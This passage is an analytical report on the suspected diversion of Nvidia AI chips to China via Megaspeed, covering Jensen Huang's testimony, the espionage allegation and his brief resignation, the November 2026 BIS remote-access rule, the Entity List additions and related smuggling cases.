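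When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public, he replied that "It was not a lie", because he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Her accusation was broader than that. His 2025 statement had covered "any" diversion, by anyone, and Singapore had charged the three men in the server fraud case three months before he made it. He may have meant only that Nvidia had no evidence of its own, but he did not say so.

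His belief about Megaspeed is weak evidence either way, because two days earlier he had told House investigators that he did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to the company or what checks Nvidia had made. He also told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating the company and its affiliates. This is more useful than his belief, because he was acknowledging that Nvidia's own checks had not settled the matter.

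Investigators may find it hard to reconstruct what Jensen Huang knew in 2025. He said "I do not recall" 138 times in his House interview, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). He also testified that he routinely deletes his messages. He remembered discussing Megaspeed with Teter but not the details. Scott has said his committee will demand that Nvidia preserve its records, but that will not recover anything Huang had already deleted.

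### No charges by early December

By early December 2026 US prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed, Alice Huang, Nvidia or Alibaba over the suspected diversion, and no authority had publicly found that any of them had broken the export rules. The joint statement refers to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", wording prosecutors use when they have not yet established a crime. The 17 people it says were charged with chip smuggling were defendants in six separate investigations.

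The Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026). A witness must hand over what prosecutors ask for. Prosecutors are not trying to convict a witness at that point, but they can decide to after reading the documents.

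## The spying allegation and Nvidia's change of chief executive, October and November 2026

On 29 October 2026, about two years into the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed, The New York Times reported that American officials had concluded Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, meaning someone who helps a spy service but is not necessarily on its staff. Officials were examining whether she had steered Nvidia chips to China, and their surveillance showed she was close to Jensen Huang, according to passages quoted in Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026).

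Officials had already briefed President Trump in 2025, and he chose not to act. He was wary of disrupting Nvidia's chip sales, which were helping to drive the stock market, and of further complicating trade with China, according to a summary of the same report in ChinaTechNews' *'Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot'* (2026).

### From the first report to the resignation

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo at first called Jensen Huang's meetings with Alice Huang "not unusual" for a chief executive who speaks with thousands of business partners a year, according to TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026).

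On 6 November, The New York Times reported that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had recruited Alice Huang. The Republican chairmen of three House committees asked Jensen Huang to explain the relationship at a closed-door briefing on 18 November. He had left Nvidia by that date, and his House interview took place on 1 December.

On Sunday 8 November Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors would investigate with outside lawyers. In the same statement the board expressed confidence in Jensen Huang and said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. Two days later Nvidia named the lawyers as Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

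Jensen Huang also wrote to employees that Sunday. In the email, which the company published as Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, he admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife and promised to cooperate with the investigation. He did not name Alice Huang or comment on whether she was a spy.

On 11 November The New York Times reported a second relationship, between Jensen Huang and an Nvidia executive who worked under him. The board met that day to consider removing him, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). He resigned as president, chief executive and director the next day. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over temporarily, and Harvey Jones, a director who once ran the software company Synopsys, became Nvidia's first board chair.

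Nvidia thanked him and gave no reason for his departure. An Associated Press report, republished as ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), attributed it to national security concerns raised by the affair. The timing suggests that the second relationship mattered at least as much. The board stood by him on Sunday, when the spying allegation was already public, but by Wednesday evening it was considering his removal. The main news in between was about a subordinate. A chief executive has power over a subordinate's pay and promotion, so a board can treat such a relationship as misconduct even if it has no connection with China.

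Nvidia's shares closed at $186.64 on 6 November. Before the market opened on 9 November they were trading 4.3 per cent lower, ChinaTechNews reported, which took roughly $195 billion off the company's value. On 12 November, the day Jensen Huang resigned, they opened 12 to 14 per cent down but had recovered to about 4 per cent down by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). Early reports that Nvidia was on course to lose about $500 billion in value describe only the start of that day, and the loss at midday was about a third of that amount.

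It is hard to tell from these prices how much investors cared about espionage. On the day of the resignation, Michael Feldman, a portfolio manager at ClearBridge Investments, was worried instead that Nvidia might carry out its technology plans less well without the man who had coordinated its suppliers and customers. He thought the plans themselves were largely settled for several years.

### The return after 11 days

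Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Nvidia's board to choose a new chief executive, but Trump said on 16 November that reinstating Jensen Huang would not be such a bad idea, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Jones then said that the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back, according to Nolan's *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). On Sunday 22 November Trump publicly called for Huang's return, and the directors voted for it unanimously the next day.

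Nvidia gave two main reasons for Jensen Huang's return. After several meetings with him, the directors were satisfied with his candour and ability to lead. They were also confident, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government", that his return posed no national security risk.

Neither reason is a finding of Kim's investigation, which the board said would continue to its conclusion. The investigation was still under way on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Restores Jensen Huang as CEO as Investigation Continues* (2026), and the committee had published no findings. The board had therefore decided twice in Jensen Huang's favour before its investigators reported, expressing confidence in him on 8 November and reinstating him as chief executive on 23 November.

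YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) questions the investigation's independence for the first of these reasons, and adds that Jones sits on the board committees that handle investigations. The reinstatement creates a more practical difficulty, because Kim's team must now ask Nvidia employees about the man who runs their company. An outside lawyer with Kim's record may well get honest answers anyway, but it would have been easier while Kress was in charge.

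The government's assurance also has limits. Trump said that the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang and that his return did not endanger national security, Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. Trump had asked for the reinstatement the day before he said this. Moments before Nvidia announced it, he told a PBS correspondent that Jensen Huang was "back where he should be", then changed this to "soon hopefully". The attorney general may have been right, but the assurance does not settle whether Alice Huang was a spy, because Jensen Huang could have been a spy's target without breaking any law.

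Nvidia's board set up a committee of independent directors for national security and export controls, and the company began looking for a chief compliance officer who would report to a board committee. Jones stayed on as chair. Trump welcomed the decision and urged Nvidia to finish its internal investigation into its compliance with export controls.

### What US officials believe about Alice Huang

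The most specific account of the allegation comes from a classified memo overseen by Secretary of State Marco Rubio. It circulated among senior Trump administration officials "last spring", most likely spring 2026, since the phrase comes from a November 2026 report. According to TechSpot's description of the memo, the ministry recruited Alice Huang to learn about American AI chips and possibly to influence Jensen Huang to push for China to get Nvidia's most advanced processors.

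Officials based their view at least partly on electronic surveillance that had lasted a year or more. According to the summary in The Straits Times' *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), The New York Times reported on 22 November that US intelligence had tracked Alice Huang's contacts with the ministry from the spring of 2025 to the autumn of 2026. It also reported that officials believed she and her business partner Kang Wei belonged to a wider network tied to Megaspeed and possible chip smuggling.

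The government has not released the memo, any intercepted message or any other underlying intelligence, and prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang with espionage. Readers have to rely on what officials told reporters about secret material, and the reports differ in how certain they sound. According to Inquisitr, The Hill wrote that officials had "concluded" she was an asset, while Politico wrote that they suspected it.

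That difference matters because contact with the ministry could mean several things. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so a businesswoman who bought American chips worth billions of dollars might have had to answer the ministry's questions. If she only answered them, she would still have been a channel to Beijing and a real concern for Nvidia. The memo makes the more serious claim that she was a recruit with instructions to cultivate Nvidia's chief executive. Outsiders can't check whether the intercepted conversations support that claim or only the milder one.

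The officials who spoke to reporters may also have wanted to influence policy. Jensen Huang had spent years pressing Washington to let Nvidia sell more in China, and the administration was split over how far to restrict the trade. An official who wanted tighter controls had a good reason to tell the press about him. That possible motive is a reason to treat the details officials chose to share with some care, but it doesn't make the intelligence false. Trump's briefing in 2025 shows that officials took it seriously long before it reached the newspapers.

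Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst who leads the Jamestown Foundation, told The New York Times that the ministry would want to influence Jensen Huang because he has a great deal of power over a technology it considers central to economic competition. This motive makes an operation plausible, but it is not evidence about what Alice Huang did.

There is even less evidence that such an operation succeeded. As ChinaTechNews points out, no public evidence establishes that she obtained Nvidia's confidential information or changed a government decision. Jensen Huang's lobbying for exports to China is poor evidence of her influence because Nvidia had an obvious commercial motive. To show that she influenced him, investigators would need to find something he asked for that Nvidia's own interests do not explain.

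### The denials

Beijing denies that Alice Huang was a spy, calling the claim "purely unsubstantiated and directed at smearing China", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO*. Governments nearly always deny running spies, so the denial by itself is weak evidence that she wasn't one. But judging by the public record, Beijing's complaint that Washington has not substantiated the charge is fair.

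On 12 November, in its first statement after the scandal broke, Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, said it took its obligation to comply with US export controls "extremely seriously" and was committed to working constructively and transparently with the American authorities. It responded to the smuggling allegation but did not address the spying allegation. If Alice Huang left in August 2025, as Megaspeed says, about a year of the contacts that US intelligence tracked took place after her departure, and the company may know nothing about them.

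Alice Huang does not appear to have denied or admitted anything in public. Her silence is weak evidence either way, because lawyers usually tell clients under criminal investigation not to talk to the press. The Jerusalem Post also reported in a headline that she is back in Beijing, where she could hardly discuss the Ministry of State Security freely, whatever the truth. If she is there, American prosecutors cannot reach her, because the United States and China have no extradition treaty.

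Nvidia has not disputed that she worked for the ministry, but says she could not have gained much. Rizzo said that the company does not share classified information with customers and that customers do not ask it to press Washington over China policy. He added that Beijing had promoted domestic alternatives such as Huawei's chips and "strictly limited imports" of Nvidia's data-centre products.

The last point has some force, since a government that was turning away Nvidia's products would have had less reason to run an agent to obtain them. However, Washington had mostly let Nvidia sell China its weaker chips, and the memo concerns the most advanced ones. Beijing could sensibly discourage its companies from depending on the weaker chips while trying to obtain the advanced ones. The assurance about classified information is narrower than it sounds, because a chip company's most valuable secrets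 are commercial and can be useful to China without being classified. They include its product plans, its allocation of scarce chips among customers, and its negotiating position in Washington.

### Access and conflict of interest

The personal relationship would have been a problem for Nvidia even if Alice Huang had never spoken to an intelligence officer. She ran the company that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia while customers were competing for chips, and Nvidia's chief executive had the final say over who got them.

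The Information dates Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang to at least 2023. If they already knew each other well when Nvidia made Megaspeed a Cloud Partner that November, someone other than him should have made the decision. Nobody has shown that he took part, and the application may have gone through the usual staff. But employees can favour a customer without being told to, because they have seen her with their boss.

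By Teter's account, Alice Huang still had access to Jensen Huang after she came under investigation, and met him in 2025 to discuss Singapore's inquiry. Most customers with a legal problem would have dealt with Nvidia's lawyers. If she was a spy, this access was also valuable because she could learn how her main supplier would react to an investigation of her company.

TechSpot says she spoke fluent English, regularly attended conferences and private executive dinners, and knew the leaders of Gigabyte, which built some of the servers later found in China. ChinaTechNews cautions that this acquaintance does not establish that Gigabyte took part in any intelligence operation. Such contacts would be useful to anyone who had to buy tens of thousands of scarce chips, not only to a spy.

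### Whether any of this reaches back to 2022

The spying allegation and the introductions to Alibaba involve the same woman, but the public evidence places them years apart.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Nvidia's sales staff introduce Alibaba to Alice Huang |
| 2023 or earlier | Jensen Huang and Alice Huang become acquainted |
| 2024 | Megaspeed starts buying chips, and a photograph shows the two together at a bar in Taipei |
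| Spring 2025 | Start of the contacts with the Ministry of State Security that US intelligence tracked |
| November 2026 | The press reports that the ministry recruited her |

No public evidence shows that Jensen Huang knew about the introductions when his staff made them. YAC News' *Jensen Huang quits Nvidia as smuggling and espionage inquiries widen* (2026) reports that the FBI is examining his relationship with Alice Huang and that what he knew has not been established, even for the later years. The two may have met before 2023, in which case he could have suggested the introductions.

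The known dates fit a more ordinary explanation just as well. Nvidia's sales staff may have found a promising buyer and brought her a large customer. That customer would have made her important to Nvidia, and important customers get to meet the chief executive. In that case, the introductions helped create the relationship rather than resulting from it.

It is even harder to say whether she was working for Chinese intelligence in 2022. The earliest publicly dated contact was in spring 2025, about three years after the introductions. But the Americans may only have begun listening then, and they would have missed any earlier conversations. ChinaTechNews dates the suspected operation to at least 2024, but the event it places in that year is the meeting in Taipei. A photograph in a bar can show that two people knew each other by then, but not that one of them had a handler.

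The assignment that officials believe she was given suggests that she was recruited later, because both tasks in the memo depended on access to Nvidia. In 2022 she was new to renting out computing power and had no known connection to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, so the ministry would have had little reason to choose her. By 2024 she had a large customer, a growing supply of chips and a personal connection to Huang, which made her far more attractive to a spy service.

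The ministry could also have backed her from the beginning and waited for her to become useful. According to TechSpot, she belonged to a group of companies and investors around Shanghai and Zhejiang province that used its connections with Shanghai officials to move from mobile games into data centres. The group also invested in a cybersecurity subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a large military supplier, although ChinaTechNews attributes that investment to Megaspeed. These ties put her close to the Chinese state, but many Chinese investors with similar ties have never worked for an intelligence agency.

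Nvidia's introductions make it less likely that the ministry backed Alice Huang early on. If it had been behind her in 2022, it could have approached Alibaba, a Chinese company, without help from an American chip designer's sales staff. Early backing is still possible, because an introduction from Nvidia would have made better cover. But The Information's three sources explain her rise without any help from the state.

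The reported assignment also does not include finding computing power for Alibaba. No public evidence shows that Alibaba knew of any tie between her and the ministry. If US officials are right about her, Nvidia's staff introduced a current or future Chinese asset to her most important customer. According to every account published so far, they would have done so unknowingly, and her work for China would not make the rentals that followed any less lawful.

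Kim's investigators could find out more by asking the sales staff how they met Alice Huang and whom they told. But the board had already defined the inquiry as one into a foreign intelligence effort against Jensen Huang when The Information published its account of 2022. Whether the inquiry covers the introductions depends on how far back Kim chooses to go.

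## New US restrictions and the replies from Alibaba and Beijing, November 2026

While Colette Kress was running Nvidia in Jensen Huang's place, the US government closed the legal route through Southeast Asia that Alibaba had used. BIS filed a rule on renting chips abroad on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. On 23 November, the day Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List.

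### What the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), as an interim final rule. It has full legal force now, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it. The text refers to "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because an executive order by President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence". The rule covers the advanced AI chips that already needed a licence for China, and the servers that contain them.

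Anyone who ships these chips to a data centre anywhere outside the US, or moves them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places, even if their access is indirect. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers, and it will consider licence applications case by case.

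The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and the department threatens import restrictions and tighter controls on chip supply against governments that tolerate evasion.

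The licence requirement for serving Chinese companies does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show each person. This exception matters particularly to Alibaba, which could rent chips in Australia, for example, to suggest products to its shoppers. But the same chips can train a language model at night, and the data centre's operator would need a way to check that Alibaba wasn't using them for that.

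The rule restricts remote access indirectly, by controlling the hardware and making the licence depend on who will use it. If a data centre starts serving a Chinese company after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence for that change of use. News summaries tend to describe the rule as treating remote access itself as an export, as does AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which relays work by the chip research firm of that name. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's guide, concludes that the rule greatly narrows BIS's 2009 position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

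Because a domestic sale is not an export, the rule appears to leave Chinese companies free to rent chips inside the United States, as ByteDance did from Oracle. Congress could close that gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), unusually attributes the text of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The agency may have wanted to distance itself from the policy, or the White House may have wanted credit for it. Either way, BIS's staff must now interpret and enforce a text that others drafted.

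### How much computing power triggers a licence

The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, the score BIS has used since 2022 to decide which chips to restrict. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator must add up the scores of the chips providing access at one data centre, or across several "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if they share resources and balance their workloads as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by spreading a cluster over several buildings.

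An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. That is 95 ordinary eight-chip servers, worth about $23 million at the prices Megaspeed recorded. The H200 belongs to a class that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits to scores below 21,000, so reaching the threshold would take at least 572 chips of that class. A 72-chip rack of Nvidia's newer GB300 scores at least 2.88 million, so five racks would exceed the threshold, and fewer might.

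A small company could still rent enough computing power to adapt an existing model or run a modest service, but almost any serious training project would need a licence. INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, would have exceeded the threshold several times over, as would many neoclouds that never thought of themselves as serving frontier developers.

Morrison Foerster also notes that the new control still covers an American chip after a foreign manufacturer has built it into a server, which affects companies that buy servers from Taiwanese or Malaysian manufacturers. American export rules often exempt a foreign-made product if US parts make up only a small share of its value, but the new control allows no such exemption.

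### Applying the rule to Megaspeed and Apex

Megaspeed's business with Apex closely matches what the rule's drafters wanted to control. Apex has a Chinese parent, Speedmatrix is not American-owned, and Malaysia is one of the five countries. Their $1.1 billion supplementary agreement alone covers about 717 million points of computing capacity, some 60 times the threshold.

If Speedmatrix had ordered another GB300 rack for Apex on 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, the supplier would have needed a licence for two reasons. The first is that the rack was going to Malaysia, which would have required a licence even if Speedmatrix had promised to rent it only to Malaysian hospitals. The second is that the supplier knew the data centre served Alibaba on a large scale. Only the second reason would have applied if the data centre had been built in Japan.

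Operators of racks that were already serving Apex have more time to get a licence. A data centre that was providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November must obtain one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The wording leaves some doubt about whether an operator that carries on without a licence breaks the law or only gives BIS a reason to cut off its supplies. A cutoff would affect Megaspeed less than most companies, since Nvidia had already stopped selling to it and the Entity List now restricts everything else it might buy from the United States.

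Other equipment was already on its way when the rule took effect. Qualifying shipments can be completed by 21 December 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

Alibaba could try to use the exception for recommender systems, but its 2024 agreement with Megaspeed does not specify a purpose. Megaspeed would need much better evidence to rely on the exception for tens of thousands of chips.

The rule may also revive the argument about whether the earlier rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster describes BIS as making "significant but contestable assertions" about data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access. The older rules required a licence for chips sent "for" companies with a Chinese parent, and BIS restated this requirement in guidance dated 31 May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A prosecutor might argue that chips are "for" a Chinese customer if a neocloud buys them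 with that customer's money to fill that customer's order, even though the neocloud owns them. Alibaba's deposits would make Megaspeed an obvious target for this argument.

The defence would have a strong case. Wiley interprets the law before November as not barring data centres from giving this kind of access, and cites BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014. The new rule describes its control as a "logical extension" of existing ones, which suggests that the law did not already require it. BIS also gave existing providers 90 days to get a licence instead of ordering them to stop. A court would probably be reluctant to punish a company for relying on advice that the agency had left in place for 17 years.

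### The seven companies on the Entity List

The Entity List additions did not depend on a threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to provide the seven companies with any item subject to US export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default. The requirement covers spare parts and ordinary American software as well as AI chips. Under the data-centre rule, Megaspeed could have asked for a case-by-case decision.

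| Country in the notice | Company | Known connection |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | The neocloud Alice Huang ran |
| Singapore | Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Megaspeed's parent |
| Singapore | Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Alibaba's subsidiary |
| Malaysia | Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Megaspeed's subsidiary, which imported most of its hardware |
| Malaysia | MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Affiliated with Megaspeed |
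| Malaysia | PT Megaspeed International | Affiliated with Megaspeed |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Megaspeed's Thai company |

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) gives the same seven names. Malaysia recognises only two of the three companies in the Malaysian group, according to 蕃新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026). The third is probably PT Megaspeed International, since "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company. BIS may have found a Malaysian address for it or listed it under the wrong country.

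The listing took effect on 23 November, when BIS placed the notice on public display, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). The notice was formally published two days later. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, made the decision.

Their stated ground was a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users or uses. The regulations also allow the committee to list a company for having taken part in harmful activity, but here it relied on risk. Bot Mutiny points out that the committee did not say any diversion had occurred.

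The notice therefore contains no finding that Apex diverted a chip, received a diverted one, or knew of a plan to divert any. It gives the same ground for all seven companies and does not explain what made Apex risky. The most obvious reason is Apex's claim over Speedmatrix's equipment, since the committee could reasonably worry about where the servers would go if the deal failed. The committee may also have had unpublished intelligence.

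The ChinaTechNews headline refers to "China Chip Diversion", which readers could easily take for an established fact. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) more accurately reports that the American and Singaporean investigations were still under way when the listing came out. An Entity List decision requires much less proof than a conviction. Officials need reasonable cause to believe that a risk exists, and they can act without hearing from the company first.

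The listing restricts goods, software and technology but does not freeze money, so Apex can still ask Megaspeed to return its deposits, and Megaspeed can still pay. But the pledged servers are now worth less as security. Apex already needed a licence to take them itself, and selling them to someone else would now be difficult because buyers and their banks tend to avoid equipment from a blacklisted company.

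Alibaba as a whole is not on the list. A separate BIS rule would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but not to the owners of listed firms, so listing Apex would not restrict its parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) also suspends that rule until 10 January 2027. In the meantime Alibaba could rent through another subsidiary, subject to the new data-centre rule, though a careful supplier would want to know whether that subsidiary was standing in for Apex.

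### Alibaba's reply and its suit against the Pentagon

Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake. It said that Apex had never diverted controlled chips in breach of US restrictions, and that it would use all available legal means to have the decision reversed.

The denial may well be true, and nothing in the notice contradicts it, but it is a weak answer because it concerns past conduct and the committee acted on a future risk. To answer the committee directly, Alibaba would have to explain what Apex was paying for, where the chips were and who had been using them. Apex's contracts and computing records could settle much of that. Publishing them would help Alibaba if it was an ordinary tenant in Malaysia, but would also reveal a good deal about how the company trains its models.

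Apex's simplest legal option is to ask the same committee to remove it from the list. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one, so a single department can keep Apex on the list. The Defense Department, which has a seat, already regards Alibaba as a company that supports the Chinese military.

A lawsuit against BIS would be harder than one against most US agencies because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the law that ordinarily lets courts overturn arbitrary or poorly reasoned government action. Apex could still argue that BIS exceeded its legal authority or violated the US Constitution, but a Singapore company has few constitutional rights to invoke. Apex therefore has fewer options than "all available legal avenues" suggests.

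Alibaba has better access to the courts in its separate dispute with the Pentagon. On 10 June 2026 the Department of Defense (2026) published its annual list of "Chinese military companies", which a 2021 law requires. Alibaba has sued over its inclusion. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's purchasing and does not require anyone to get an export licence, but it can damage a company's reputation with investors and customers. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026) describes the June update as significant.

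DJI, the Chinese drone maker, sued over the same list in October 2024 and lost in September 2025, although the judge rejected some of the Pentagon's reasons. At that pace, a court would not normally have decided Alibaba's challenge to a June 2026 listing by early December. In 2021, a judge blocked the phone maker Xiaomi's designation under an earlier law, and the Pentagon then dropped it.

Winning against the Pentagon would not remove Apex from the Entity List, because the two listings rest on different laws and evidence. It could still help in the committee, where the Defense Department would have one less reason to vote no. A loss would give the department another reason to vote no, and Alibaba may see officials cite one listing in support of the other.

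### The effect on Chinese developers and their suppliers

Computing capacity was already scarce, and Chinese developers rushed to secure it before the rule arrived. Nvidia had also begun to restrict the rental trade. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported on 7 November that Nvidia had told cloud providers abroad to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Megaspeed would probably not have met this requirement, since Alibaba was its largest client.

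Two days later, Downing (2026) wrote in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that supply was running short through both of China's legal routes to Nvidia's computing power, which are renting abroad and buying weaker chips that comply with the rules. Black-market prices for racks with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, had surged to $2.8 million. Megaspeed recorded paying more than that for a 72-chip GB300 rack in 2025, so the black-market price probably refers to a much smaller machine.

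The government's rule is far stricter than Nvidia's quota. A large cloud company could have earned 49 per cent of its revenue from China and still met the quota, but under the rule it needs a licence once its Chinese customers are using the equivalent of 760 H100s. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia then told its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. If The Information's sources are right, Nvidia had introduced Alibaba to new suppliers in Southeast Asia four years earlier, so the warning was a complete change of advice.

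AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out. Delayed contracts may still go ahead if BIS grants licences, so the permanent loss could be much smaller. Still, the figure suggests that customers and lenders took the rule seriously well before the February deadline.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and use data centres abroad mainly for running finished models. This is partly because of the threshold, since training a large model needs thousands of chips working closely together, and that arrangement requires a licence. A finished model can serve users from many small sites with a few hundred chips each, which would not need a licence as long as they were separate enough that BIS would not count them as linked.

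Developers can move training back to China only if there are enough good chips there. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If each uses about as much power as Megaspeed's did, that is around a million chips. Customs records show less than a seventh of that number entering Malaysia and Indonesia for Megaspeed. The estimate may include chips that Nvidia sold lawfully before the US government restricted them, or later under licence, so it is not a measure of smuggling. Even if the estimate is right, developers that had planned to train on the newest Blackwell racks in Malaysia would have to use older hardware, Chinese chips or any H200s that BIS allows them to import.

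A Malaysian neocloud now needs American approval for its next shipment of advanced AI chips even if it has never had a Chinese customer, while Microsoft or Amazon can expand nearby without a licence. This gives a hospital or bank in Kuala Lumpur that wants new capacity quickly a reason to choose the American company. Udinmwen quotes one reaction to Nvidia's earlier quota, that it "will definitely hurt business", and the government's rule affects many more businesses than the quota did.

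Operators that already serve Chinese companies can apply for a licence, reduce those customers' share to below the threshold, or find new tenants by 17 February. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, and use the comment period to question how BIS adds up computing power. Finding new tenants will be hardest for operators that built or leased space for one large Chinese contract. If Megaspeed stops paying for its space in Malaysia, for example, YTL may have to rely on the bank guarantee.

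### Beijing's restraint

Beijing's response was restrained after Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month. China could have retaliated. It dominates the processing of rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and in 2025 it won concessions from Washington by threatening to cut off supplies.

The two governments were also still observing parts of a truce from that dispute. In November 2025 BIS suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of listed companies for a year, and China suspended new restrictions on rare earths at the same time. The BIS rule would affect far more Chinese businesses than the listing of Apex. BIS extended the suspension by only two months, a week before it filed the remote-access rule. The short extension gave Beijing a reason not to start a new dispute over Alibaba's rented chips.

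Beijing may also have minded the loss of those chips less than Alibaba did. Chinese officials had been pressing companies to buy domestic alternatives to Nvidia, and a rule that makes it harder to rent American chips abroad gives Alibaba another reason to do so. In the short term, the rule leaves Chinese developers with less computing power, and Huawei and other domestic suppliers may not be able to make up the difference. Beijing can wait to see how many licences BIS grants before deciding how much the rule has hurt it. The suspension of the subsidiaries rule ends on 10 January 2027, five weeks before existing data centres must have their licences.

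## The argument over how to stop China obtaining American AI chips

The Economist's *America must get serious about Chinese chip spying* (2026), an unsigned editorial giving the magazine's own view, appeared on 18 November, the day before the new rule on remote access took effect. Hindustan Times reprinted it a day later. The editorial urges Washington to take Chinese spying over chips much more seriously, and it draws a broad lesson from the Nvidia case: "The Jensen Huang affair exposes an AI underworld".

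Evidence about Megaspeed can't support that lesson by itself, because even if prosecutors proved the most serious suspicions about one company, nobody would know how many others were doing the same. The headline also combines espionage and smuggling, which need different remedies. Better counterintelligence might protect Nvidia's chief executive from a spy, but it would do little about the smugglers American prosecutors have charged, most of whom seem to have been after money.

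### The smuggling cases

In the largest case, prosecutors accuse Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, according to Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026). Agents arrested him and two colleagues on 19 March 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

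The $2.5 billion is the value of what the sham company bought. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, all from April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that most of the other servers went there, because the company had nowhere to store or use so many.

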